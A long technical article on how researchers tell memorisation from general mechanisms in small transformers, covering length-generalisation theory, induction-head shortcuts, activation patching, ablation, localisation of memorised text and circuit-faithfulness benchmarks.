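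Changing a task's format tested the conjecture more strongly than sorting tasks into easy and hard ones. Parity has no short program, but it has one if the model writes the running result after each 1 in the input, with markers to help it keep its place. Most models trained this way on inputs of more than about 35 digits reached perfect accuracy on 50-digit inputs.

Zhou and colleagues say that their conjecture describes only a model's behaviour. A model that passes a length test may not contain the corresponding program, so finding its circuit is a separate task.

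Huang and colleagues proved part of the conjecture using a related language called C-RASP. A C-RASP program counts the positions that meet some condition, and adds, subtracts and compares the counts. To check whether a string has more a's than b's, for example, it counts both and compares the totals. An extended version can also look at nearby positions, which is enough to build an induction head.

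The theorem is about an idealised learner that, for each context size $n$, considers all transformers that are right on every input up to length $n/2$ and picks one that comes close to minimising a penalty on complexity. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then beyond some value of $n$ the chosen transformer is also right on every input up to length $n$. This is because the penalty leaves only a finite number of possible algorithms, and as the inputs get longer, each wrong algorithm eventually makes a mistake and the learner rules it out.

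They also proved that some tasks have no solution of this kind. If an input of length $n$ is split in half, the transformers covered by the theorem can process the second half using only a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ from the first, roughly enough to store a few counts. Copying an arbitrary string of length $n/2$ takes a number of bits proportional to $n$, so no single algorithm of this kind can do it at all lengths.

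Huang and colleagues tested transformers on 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised to longer strings on the 13 and failed on the other four. One surprisingly simple task they failed was checking whether the last letter other than "e" was a "b", which requires reliably finding the most recent relevant token.

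Yang and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2026. They devised a procedure that decides whether a given regular language has a C-RASP program, and applied it to 125 languages. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training lengths for languages with a C-RASP program, and collapsed soon after 50 letters for the others.

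The failures are more convincing than the successes because of how the researchers selected models. For each language, they chose the settings that did best on the longest test strings, and their main results show the best random seed. The models still failed on languages without a program. The successes show that some training runs produce models that work on longer strings, but a typical run might do worse.

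None of this establishes how long the training inputs have to be. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes the guarantee as applying to a sequence of transformers trained on ever longer inputs. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account its authors know of, but notes that C-RASP does not bound the length or number of training examples needed.

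The theory is most useful for choosing how to test a small model that may have memorised its data. If the rule has no C-RASP program, failure on longer inputs is weak evidence of memorisation, because a model that had learned the rule up to the training length would probably fail too. If a program exists, failure is stronger evidence, although the model may also fail because its training inputs were too short.

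### A positional shortcut or an induction head

In *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025), Kawata, Song and colleagues worked out when training data lead a model to a shortcut instead of an induction head. Each of their sequences contains a trigger token twice, and the model has to predict that the token after the first trigger will also follow the second. In training, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the first pair and the second trigger. Call this number $\ell$. For $\ell = 3$, the sequence looks like this:

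| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | x | x | trigger | answer | x | x | x | trigger |

An induction head finds the earlier trigger and copies the next token. A positional shortcut copies the token at position $(T+1)/2$ when the input ends at position $T$, so it copies position 5 when the input ends at position 9. Both are always right on the training data. Moving the first trigger to position 2 distinguishes the two, because the answer is then at position 3 but the shortcut still copies position 5.

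Kawata and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer after one large gradient step on each of its two weight matrices. Attention starts evenly spread, so a sequence with gap $\ell$ contributes to the weights roughly in proportion to $1/\ell$. If a fraction $q_\ell$ of the training sequences have that gap, they strengthen one positional link by about $q_\ell/\ell$. Sequences with other gaps strengthen other positional links, but every sequence strengthens the induction head. The total strengthening of the induction head is therefore the sum of $q_\ell/\ell$ over all gaps, shared among the $N_{\mathrm{trg}}$ trigger tokens.

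The outcome depends on how the strongest positional link compares with the sum, which Kawata and colleagues call the max-sum ratio:

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

If $R$ is below a threshold of order $1/N_{\mathrm{trg}}$, the model gets the right answer wherever the two triggers are. If $R$ is above a second threshold of the same order, the model fails on some arrangements of the triggers. The exact constants are unknown.

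With a single gap, $R$ is 1. With gaps from 3 to 8 in equal proportions, it falls to about 0.27. Gaps from 10 to 15 cover an equally wide range but give about 0.20, because the values of $1/\ell$ are closer together. Both longer gaps and more varied gaps therefore help to lower $R$.

Longer gaps also take more compute to train on. If gaps start at 1 and all are equally common, the range needed grows exponentially with the number of triggers. If they start at about $N_{\mathrm{trg}}$, a range proportional to $N_{\mathrm{trg}}$ is enough. The mixture that brings $R$ down to $1/N_{\mathrm{trg}}$ with the least compute uses gaps from 1 to $N_{\mathrm{trg}}$, each with a frequency proportional to its length. With four triggers, gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would make up 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the data.

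The experiments agreed with the theory. Accuracy on rearranged sequences rose as Kawata and colleagues widened the range of gaps, and more triggers required a wider range. As the gaps became more varied, the model also made fewer errors in which it copied from the place the shortcut points to. This is better evidence that the mechanism changed than a rise in accuracy alone. A three-layer transformer with ordinary training showed the same trend, but more gradually.

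The proof covers sequences longer than those in training, up to the model's maximum context. Kawata and colleagues did not test these longer sequences in their experiments; they moved the first trigger but kept total lengths within the trained range. The one-layer model also had an easier task than a normal transformer. It did not have to learn a previous-token head, because each position's input already included the previous token's identity.

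More variety in training doesn't necessarily produce a mechanism that works at any distance. Nevermann and Gros trained models on copying distances from 0 up to a maximum between 5 and 50. Models trained on a wider range did more correct copying beyond it, but the improvement was smaller than the increase in the range. The models had apparently learned a mechanism that works somewhat past the distances they were trained on, whereas distance would not have affected a true lookup.

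### Altered inputs at the same length

Two models can have similar held-out loss but behave very differently on inputs of the same length. In one toy experiment, two small attention-only transformers learned to continue 24-letter sequences, each a random block of six letters repeated four times. One model had two layers. The other had one layer, modified so that each key can include information about the previous token, which allows a single layer to form an induction head. Their test losses were 1.40 and 1.24.

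In training, copying from the first block and copying from the latest block always give the same result. To tell the two apart, the experimenter used sequences that start with two different blocks, such as XYZRST and ABCDEF, and measured the loss on the last 12 letters for two possible continuations.

| Last 12 letters | One-layer model | Two-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| repeat the first block | 0.99 | 0.73 |
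| repeat the second block | 0.73 | 6.42 |

The two-layer model gave a much higher probability to the first block's continuation. Its loss on the second block's continuation was 6.42, far worse than the 3.26 from giving all 26 letters equal probability. The one-layer model gave a slightly higher probability to the second block's continuation. The experimenter had predicted both results from the models' attention patterns. The training rule doesn't cover such sequences, so neither continuation is correct. The test therefore shows that the models learned different procedures, but not that either is better. It also compares only one model of each kind.

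Good test accuracy can also come entirely from a statistical cue. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to tell whether a path led from one point to another in random graphs with 24 points and 24 one-way links. It reached over 80 per cent test accuracy after about 2,000 training steps. But points with many links are more likely to be connected, and further tests suggested that the model relied on this correlation.

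Abbe and colleagues then removed the cue. Their new graphs were either one cycle of $2n$ points or two cycles of $n$ points, so every point had the same number of links. No set of fewer than $n$ links gives any information about the answer. A model with 10 million parameters could not learn this version for cycles of 7 or more within 100,000 steps. High accuracy on the random graphs was therefore poor evidence that the model could follow a path.

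Researchers can also design the task to rule out shortcuts before training. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) replaces tokens with freshly drawn random vectors. The last vector is correlated with one earlier vector at a random position, and the model has to output a transformed copy of the vector after that one. The model therefore can't memorise fixed pairs or copy from a fixed position. Transformers that solved the task had a previous-token head and an induction head.

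Gonon and colleagues then retrained only the input and output layers on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, and kept the rest of the model frozen. The model learned the new task quickly. This is a harder test than rearranging familiar tokens, because the frozen heads had to work on a completely different kind of data. It doesn't show that the model could have handled the characters without any retraining.

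A model may fail on any altered input only because the input looks strange. One can test for this with a second alteration that is just as unusual but leaves the shortcut's answer correct. If the model succeeds on the second input and fails on the first, the shortcut is the more likely explanation.

### Holding out cases where similarity gives the wrong answer

A random split usually leaves held-out cases surrounded by similar training cases, so a model can do well by interpolating between the training cases. Barron and White's test on withheld sums had this weakness. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, chose a rule for which interpolation gives the wrong answer.

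The model predicts the next state of a row of 101 cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbours, and is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. This rule is known as XOR. There are only eight possible patterns of three cells, and Gray removed all direct training on the result of one of them. Suppose the missing pattern is 111, which gives 1:

| Pattern | Cells that differ from 111 | Next value |
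|---|---|---|
| 110, 101, 011 | 1 | 0 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 2 | 1 |
| 000 | 3 | 0 |

The three most similar patterns all give 0. Changing any one cell reverses the result, so whichever pattern is missing, the patterns most similar to it all give the opposite result. Gray proved that nearest-neighbour methods and several other predictors based on similarity must get the missing case wrong.

A random split would have been almost useless here, because a model could memorise a table of eight results, one for each pattern, and get every held-out row right. With 20,000 training rows, each pattern appears about 250,000 times in the starting rows alone. If one pattern is left out of training, the table is missing a result, and a model that guesses it from similar patterns gets it wrong.

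Something in the training data still has to determine the missing value. Gray's two-layer transformer predicted four steps in a row, using each prediction as the input for the next. If it gave the wrong value for 111, nearby cells would get the wrong input one step later, and many of those cells did count towards the training loss. Gray checked that the missing value can be worked out from two steps but not from one.

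After 50 epochs, only 8 of 80 runs had recovered the missing value. Gray then trained for 220 epochs on the patterns that had failed at first, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. The second figure covers only those patterns, so it is not an overall success rate.

The missing value is a single bit, so a model with no preference would be right half the time by luck. The successes are still convincing because accuracy on the missing pattern stayed near zero until accuracy on the other patterns passed about 85 per cent, and then rose sharply. A successful run therefore had to reverse the answer that similarity favours.

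Gray also tested a model that predicted only one step, which removes the indirect information. The model recovered nothing in 10 runs and scored 63.1 per cent, about the same as always giving the most common answer. The main results report this control for a more complicated rule with 32 patterns, where the proof about similarity doesn't apply. Running the same control on XOR would give more direct evidence.

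The title slightly overstates the result, since the model got indirect information about the missing case. But the experiment shows that a small transformer can use such information to override what similar cases suggest.

A similar test can use the story about the miller. After "the old kettle woke and the old", the most similar training passage favours "miller". Even if the model predicts "miller", one can compare the probability it gives "kettle" here with the probability it gives "kettle" after "the old lantern woke and the old". If "kettle" is consistently more likely when it appears earlier in the prompt, and the same holds for many other words, the model is using the earlier occurrence.

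## Finding which parts of the network produce the answer

If a model consistently gives "kettle" a higher probability when the word has appeared earlier in the prompt, something in the network must carry information from that earlier position to the last one. Behavioural tests can't show which components do this, so researchers change activations inside the network while it processes a prompt and measure how the prediction changes.

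### Patching one head at a time

Take a model like the one trained on the short story, with two layers and two attention heads in each. Suppose it has learned the following, although the researcher doesn't know this yet:

- Head 1.1, in the first layer, is a previous-token head.
- Head 1.2 has no effect on these prompts.
- Head 2.1, in the second layer, is an induction head that relies on head 1.1.
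- Head 2.2 slightly raises the logit of every word that has already appeared in the prompt, whatever came before it.

Activation patching then takes four steps. The scores are invented.

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "the old kettle fell and the old", and store every head's output. The score $m$ is the logit of "kettle" minus the logit of "lantern", which here is 4.
2. Run the model on a corrupted prompt of the same length that differs in one word, "the old lantern fell and the old". The score is now −4.
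3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one head's output with its stored output from the clean run. Let the rest of the network compute as usual.
4. Calculate the normalised effect:

$$E = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

An effect of 0 means patching the head changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean score. The table also gives results for another corrupted prompt, "the young kettle fell and the old".

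| Head patched | Score, "lantern" prompt | Effect | Score, "young" prompt | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1.2 | −4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 2 | 0.75 | 4 | 1 |
| 2.2 | −2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

Patching head 1.1 has no effect on the "lantern" prompt, although the induction head can't work without it. Head 1.1 records that "old" came just before the word to be copied, which is true in both prompts. Patching can only reveal a head whose relevant output differs between the two runs.

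The "young" prompt keeps "kettle" but removes the earlier "old", so the induction head has nothing to match. Patching head 1.1 restores the match. Heads 1.1 and 2.1 work in series, so restoring either one is enough, and each has an effect of 1. The effects of different heads therefore don't have to add up to 1.

Head 2.2 looks like a weak induction head on the "lantern" prompt. On the "young" prompt its effect is 0, because it promotes "kettle" whether or not "old" came before it. The choice of corrupted prompt therefore determines which part of the behaviour the researcher studies. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, makes the same point and keeps a fixed corrupted version of every prompt.

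The ratio can also mislead. Barez and colleagues warn that it can fall below 0 or rise far above 1, especially when the clean and corrupted scores are close. If those scores were 4 and 3.9, a shift of 0.3 would count as an effect of 3. It helps to report the raw scores as well.

### Whether a component is needed, and whether a set is enough

Ablation removes part of the network's computation on the clean prompt. The researcher can replace a head's output with zeros, its average over many prompts, or its output on another prompt, which is called resampling.

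To measure whether a component is needed, Barez and colleagues calculate the share of the score that disappears without it:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{m_{\text{ablated}}}{m_{\text{clean}}}$$

In the example, setting head 2.1 to zero lowers the score from 4 to 1, so its necessity is 0.75. Removing head 1.1 has the same result, because the induction head then finds no match. Removing head 2.2 lowers the score to 3, so its necessity is 0.25.

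To test whether a proposed circuit is enough to produce the answer, the researcher keeps it and replaces the output of everything else. If the researcher keeps heads 1.1 and 2.1 and sets the output of the other two heads to zero, the score is 3, or 75 per cent of the original.

These simple ratios assume that a model with every component replaced would score 0. This fails if the replacements come from the "lantern" prompt, which push the score towards −4. Ablating head 2.1 in this way gives a score of −2 and an impossible-looking necessity of 1.5. Mueller and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting the score of the empty circuit, in which every component has its replacement value:

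$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $C$ is the proposed circuit, $N$ is the full network and $f$ is the circuit's faithfulness. With replacements from the "lantern" prompt, the circuit of heads 1.1 and 2.1 scores 2, so its faithfulness is $(2+4)/(4+4)$, or 0.75, the same as with zeros.

The two measures can give different results. Head 1.1 is needed, but it can't produce "kettle" on its own. If a model had two complete induction circuits, either one might be enough, and neither would be needed.

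Researchers can also patch a single connection, replacing what one component passes to another and leaving its other outputs alone. Gibson and colleagues did something similar when they ablated connections in their Markov-chain models. Large models have so many connections that researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead of testing each one. Four heads can be kept or removed in only 16 combinations, so it makes sense to test them all.

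### Memorised passages can be localised too

The methods that find circuits also find components that reproduce memorised text, so finding a circuit doesn't show that the model has learned a general rule. Two older studies found such components in language models much larger than the story model.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested five methods for finding the MLP neurons behind a memorised passage. In one test, they trained only a small random set of weights to memorise a sentence about a fact that became known in 2021. They therefore knew which neurons were correct and could check whether each method found them.

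In the other test, the researchers used each method to look for the neurons behind a passage that the model had memorised during ordinary training, then switched off the neurons it picked out. Both tests ranked the five methods in the same order. With the best method, switching off 0.5 per cent of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, made the model forget an average of 57.7 per cent of the tokens in the target passage. Switching them off also damaged the model's recall of other memorised passages, so the neurons weren't specific to one text.

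Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, gave GPT-Neo 125M (125 million parameters) the first 50 tokens of 100-token paragraphs from its training data. The model reproduced the remaining 50 tokens exactly for 442 paragraphs. They compared these with 12,422 paragraphs where it got at most the first ten tokens right.

To find weights that mattered for the memorised paragraphs, the researchers calculated gradients for an objective of making those paragraphs less likely while leaving the model's other predictions unchanged. Attention head 2 in layer 1 stood out. They then trained the model to forget a memorised paragraph by changing only the 0.1 per cent of weights with the largest gradients. This worked at least as well as changing all the weights and did less damage to other paragraphs. Changing a random 0.1 per cent did not work.

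The head attended most to rare words. In one paragraph, replacing just the word "email" made the model's output diverge from the original text 45 tokens earlier, even though "email" came about 20 tokens before the part it had to generate. A head that picks out rare words could be useful on any text. Removing it might stop a recitation without removing the stored passage, because the model would lose the cue for which passage to recite.

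### Newer studies disagree about where memorisation is

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) ranked individual weights by how much they had contributed to memorisation during training. They used Pythia models and counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. For each model, they took 64 memorised passages and 64 others as controls.

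In the billion-parameter version, setting about 0.002% of the weights to zero stopped nearly all the recitation and changed the loss on the control passages by less than 0.1. In models up to that size, intervening on a single attention head was enough.

Eichin and colleagues tested the ablation on the same passages they had used to choose the weights. The experiment therefore shows that reciting those passages depends on the chosen weights, but it is weaker evidence about memorised passages in general.

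Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained an on/off switch for each attention head, aiming to turn off as many heads as possible without increasing the loss on ordinary text. In GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), the number of heads they turned off depended on the text they used to choose them.

| Heads turned off | Passages recited | Perplexity on WikiText |
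|---|---|---|
| none | 5,540 | 10.08 |
| 729 of 1,200, chosen using WikiText | 473 | 9.16 |
| 729 of 1,200, chosen at random | 330 | 146.82 |
| 558 of 1,200, chosen using another benchmark, LAMBADA | 1,133 | not given |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. The small improvement on WikiText may only reflect that the heads were chosen using other text from the same benchmark. The rows for random removal also need some caution, because the counts for removing 729 and 558 heads are identical, and at least one set is probably a copying error.

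Random removal reduced recitation even more than careful removal, but it also ruined the model. A fall in recitation is therefore weak evidence on its own that a component is specifically involved in memorisation. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude from their different sets of heads that memorisation is distributed across attention. *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal, 2025) instead attributes it mainly to attention in the deeper layers, whereas Stoehr and colleagues found their head near the bottom of the network.

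These findings may be compatible. To recite a passage, a model has to recognise it from the prompt, retrieve the next token and rank that token above the alternatives. Interfering with any of these steps can stop the recitation. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) also recommends analysing different forms of memorisation separately, since a model can sometimes fill in part of a memorised passage using its general knowledge of language.

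Counting recited passages adds to the confusion, because one wrong token makes an entire recitation fail. A modest change to each prediction can therefore cause a large fall in the count, as with whole-sequence scores in length tests. For a small model, the logit difference at each token is more informative.

### Evidence for a general mechanism

A circuit counts as a general mechanism only if it passes tests that a stored answer would fail. The most obvious test is whether the same components matter on held-out inputs. A researcher who used "old kettle" to find heads 1.1 and 2.1 should also ablate them on prompts with word pairs that never occurred in training. If removing them hurts performance only on the training passages, they probably help the model recite memorised text.

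Patching should also move the answer to the value that the rule predicts. It is easy to damage a prediction, and much harder to change it to one particular new answer. Addition gives a good example:

| Run | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 238 + 145 | 383 |
| B | 234 + 145 | 379 |

In run A, 8 + 5 carries a 1 into the tens column. In run B, 4 + 5 carries nothing. Suppose a head seems to transmit the carry. If it does, copying its output from run A into run B should change run B's answer from 379 to 389, which neither run gives on its own. If the head had instead retrieved the whole answer from memory, copying its output would be more likely to produce 383, the answer from run A.

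Even a precise change isn't enough to show general learning if the model could have memorised the patched information. In Gibson and colleagues' experiment, patching switched the model from one training chain's stored probabilities to another's. Both sums in the table should therefore be absent from the training data.

Random components of the same size should not have the same effect as the chosen ones. This comparison is weak with only four heads, because a random pair has a one in six chance of being the best of the six possible pairs. Comparing a small group of neurons with many random groups of the same size is a much stronger test.

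The researcher also has to decide what the mechanism is before looking at the data meant to confirm it, because testing many components will produce some impressive results by luck. Twelve heads at ten token positions make 120 candidates. If all of them are useless and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test, about six will pass the first one. Each of those has only a 5 per cent chance of passing again on independent data, so probably none will.

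### An addition model tested on untouched data

*What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a forum post from September 2026, describes this kind of check on a transformer trained to add three-digit numbers. The model has 599,296 parameters and three layers, with four heads per layer.

Linear probes recovered the output digits perfectly from the model's activations on held-out sums, and the carries almost perfectly. The author then patched activations to test whether the model used this information, and found that some attention components had strong and specific effects on the answer.

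The author then froze the list of candidate mechanisms and tested them on data not used to find them. Each candidate had to work in both directions and leave unrelated digits of the answer unchanged. The tests also included controls. Some candidates passed, but others failed despite having looked convincing on the sums used to find them.

The post doesn't give the number of candidates or how many of them failed, so it provides no estimate of how often such findings are wrong. It does show that the problem can arise even on a task where the correct carries are known exactly.

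The model could have had a general way to add despite these failures. A different study, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), reports exact, understandable algorithms in 49 small transformers trained to near-perfect accuracy. The addition model could contain such an algorithm, and a researcher could still be wrong about which heads carry it out.

### When the replacement changes the result

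Suppose head 1.2 always outputs the same vector, and a later MLP depends on it. Setting the head's output to zero would ruin the model's predictions, even though a constant output can't carry information about "kettle". Replacing the output with its average would change nothing, because the output never varies.

Replacing a head's output with its average can also cause problems. If a head copies "kettle" on one prompt and "lantern" on another, its average output might never occur on a real prompt, and later layers may respond to it unpredictably. Resampling avoids this for a single head because the replacement is always an output the model has produced. Mueller and colleagues prefer matched corrupted prompts for this reason. But resampling also hides anything the two prompts have in common, as happened with head 1.1.

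Eichin and colleagues found that setting weights to zero worked about as well as replacing them with their group's average, but they didn't test activations, and other models may behave differently. Repeating an ablation with all three kinds of replacement takes little compute on a small model, and any disagreement between the results can be informative. For example, if ablating a head affects the answer only when its output is set to zero, the head is probably supplying a constant.

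### When other components take over

An ablation can also miss a component that has a backup. Suppose heads 2.1 and 2.2 were both induction heads, each adding 3 to the logit of "kettle", and adding 2 was enough to make it the top prediction. Removing either head alone would leave the answer unchanged, so both would seem unnecessary if we measured only accuracy, but removing both would make the model fail.

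Removing one head lowers the logit by 3, so measuring logits would reveal part of the problem. But this can miss a component's effect if another component in a later layer responds to the missing output and compensates for it, so removing components in combinations is safer. Barez and colleagues say that circuits typically explain only 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, partly because models often have several redundant pathways.

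The components that remain after an ablation may also behave differently. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured this using attention entropy, which is higher when a head spreads its attention over more positions. On memorised passages, the 1,024 heads of Pythia-2.8B had a total entropy of about 2,130. After the researchers turned off 396 heads, the remaining 628 had a total of about 2,290.

They suggest that removing heads changed the input to later layers, which made the remaining heads attend less sharply, but they did not test this. The totals do show that the remaining heads changed, because entropy can't be negative, so those 628 heads could not have had a total above 2,130 before. A large ablation therefore measures both the loss of some components and the resulting changes in the rest, so smaller ablations are easier to interpret.

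### Simplified models that fail on new data

A simplified account of how a head works may be accurate only on familiar inputs, even when a researcher has found the right head. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on small transformers that had learned to close brackets.

Their sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep in training. To predict the right closing bracket after "( [ ]", for example, a model has to recognise that the round bracket is still open. The transformers had two layers with one attention head each. The first layer seemed to compute each bracket's nesting depth, and the second used this to attend to the latest unmatched opening bracket.

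Friedman and colleagues simplified the queries and keys in the second layer by keeping only the dimensions that captured most of their variation. With four dimensions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On sequences with unfamiliar patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Someone who studied only the simplified model would underestimate how well the original generalised.

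A different simplification had the opposite problem. Friedman and colleagues forced the second layer to put all its attention on the highest-scoring bracket. This version closely matched the original on unfamiliar patterns, but it did slightly better on sequences nested more deeply than in training, where the original got about 75 per cent right. Someone judging the original by this version would therefore overestimate how well it handles greater depth.

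They found similar gaps in larger models that predict the next character of code. The models had trained on Java, and the simplified versions matched the originals less closely on other languages than on Java.

A practical check is to run the simplified model on longer inputs, rearranged inputs and any others the explanation is supposed to cover, and confirm that it makes the same individual predictions as the original. Comparing accuracy isn't enough, because two models can both get 75 per cent right while making different mistakes.

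### Current standards

Mueller and colleagues' 2025 benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them. This prevents a method from looking good only because its author chose a convenient size. They summarise the results in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is a circuit containing at most a fraction $k$ of the connections. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that produce the right answer. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the full model's, so 0 is best.

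The difference between CPR and CMD matters for a model that both copies and memorises. Suppose an induction head adds 4 to the logit of "kettle" and a stored passage adds 1 to the logit of "miller". If the score is the "kettle" logit minus the "miller" logit, the full model scores 3 and the induction head alone scores 4. The head's faithfulness is therefore 4/3, assuming that an empty circuit scores 0. Leaving the stored passage out of the circuit gives a better CPR but a worse CMD. A good CPR can therefore show that a general mechanism is present, but not that it accounts for everything the model does.

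The benchmark provides separate training, validation and test data for each task. In one task, the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". A private test set for this task uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data, which guards against circuits that work only for particular words, but not against circuits that depend on the sentence template.

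In a 2026 survey that covers more than circuits, Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether estimated effects match real interventions, how much of the behaviour a mechanism explains, and whether the result is stable. They also recommend checking whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific, and whether the explanation helps people predict what the model will do. To test necessity and sufficiency, they recommend comparing the components with random ones of the same size.

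Specificity is a component's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and several control behaviours. For a small model, reciting training passages would be a useful control. But low specificity doesn't necessarily count against a general mechanism, because an induction head may also help the model recite, for example when a training passage contains repeated phrases.

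Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the pass thresholds have no firm theoretical basis, and that running every test can take a lot of compute. Compute is less of a problem for a model with four heads, where the main difficulty is often keeping track of exactly what one tested.

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that reruns interpretability experiments and checks them against their reports. Of the 30 projects it was applied to, over 90 per cent had at least one reproducibility failure. This is not an estimate of how much published research is wrong, because AI agents produced 20 of the projects and a single failed check in any of three runs counted as a failure. In one project, a measure of how well a circuit matched the model was 0.66 originally and 0.72 when rerun. The circuits overlapped, but the original score came from only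 a subset of the examples.

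## Partial structure that never works as a circuit

A component can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a second-layer head might attend from the last word of "the old kettle fell and the old" to "kettle", as an induction head would. But the head's output might raise the logits of all nouns equally, or a later MLP might cancel it. Until someone checks the head's effect on the prediction, the attention pattern is evidence only of local structure, like the weak signs in the story model.

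### What a part must do to belong to a circuit

To count as part of an induction circuit, the head has to meet three requirements:

1. **It receives the right input.** The head should find "kettle" because "old" came before it. If we change the first "old" to "young", the head should stop attending to "kettle".
2. **It passes its output to something that uses it.** Patching only the connection from this head to a later part, or to the final logits, should change what happens there.
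3. **It changes the answer as the rule predicts.** If we insert the head's output from a prompt about a lantern, the model should favour "lantern".

A previous-token head can meet the first requirement in a model where no later head uses its output. Scores for single parts can therefore be high before the model shows the behaviour. *Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers*, for instance, found that the scores for copying, routing and behaviour crossed their thresholds in no fixed order.

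Editing a network's weights can sometimes connect information in its activations to its output. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization During Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) studied networks that had memorised their training data. Their activations still held information that a probe could use to generalise, but their outputs made little use of it. Editing the weights made this information available to the networks themselves, and in many cases generalisation improved without any further training.

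*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a structure that did become part of a working mechanism. The researchers trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, which requires counting characters. During training, the model's activations came to represent the counts in order along a curve. Early on, ablating the part of the activations that held the count had no effect. As the curve formed, the same ablation did more and more damage, and the model predicted fewer line breaks, as expected if it could no longer track the count.

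### Attention that predicts a rule but works against it

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fitted the training data equally well, because every training string satisfied both or neither. The counting rule calls a string true if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

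The string "())(" shows where the rules differ:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Violation | no | no | yes | no |

The string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the counting rule gives true. But by position 3 there have been more closing than opening brackets, so the nesting rule gives false. Li and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 such strings, none of which appeared in training. They scored answers by the nesting rule, so a model that follows it gets 100 per cent and a model that counts gets 0.

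The models had one to three layers, two or four heads per layer, and about 53,000 to 153,000 parameters. Li and colleagues varied the weight decay, the starting weights and the order of the data. Every model got at least 99 per cent of familiar strings right. On the new strings, 66 models scored exactly 0 and 28 scored at least 90 per cent. Only three models followed the nesting rule on every string.

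The researchers then looked for attention patterns that reflect nesting. Each model gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket, so they measured attention from that marker. They counted a head as tracking violations in a string if, for some threshold, every violation got at least that much attention and every other position got less, or the reverse. A head counts as hierarchical if it does this on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contain both violations and other positions.

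Nearly all the hierarchical heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head always attends more to violations, while a sign-matching head does so only if the last bracket is a violation and otherwise attends more to other positions. Among models with a hierarchical head on familiar strings, 81 per cent had the sign-matching type, 9 per cent the violation-detecting type and 8 per cent both.

Hierarchical heads were a good sign that a model would follow the nesting rule. Of the two- and three-layer models that had one on familiar strings, 96 per cent labelled more than half of the new strings by that rule. However, only 68 per cent of the models that did this had such a head. One-layer models had no hierarchical heads and never learned to nest.

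To test whether the heads were responsible, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy on the new strings fell in models with violation-detecting heads but rose in models with sign-matching heads, so the sign-matching heads' attention patterns had been suppressing the rule, even though they predicted its presence. Replacing each head's attention with its average pattern gave the same result, as did ablating one head at a time, but the effects of ablation were smaller.

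A sign-matching head meets the first two requirements, because it responds to nesting and later parts of the model use its output, but it fails the third, because it pushes the answer the wrong way. This may be because all the new strings end with equal totals, so the last bracket is never a violation. The head then attends away from the brackets that break the nesting rule, and its output may be similar to its output on a properly nested string.

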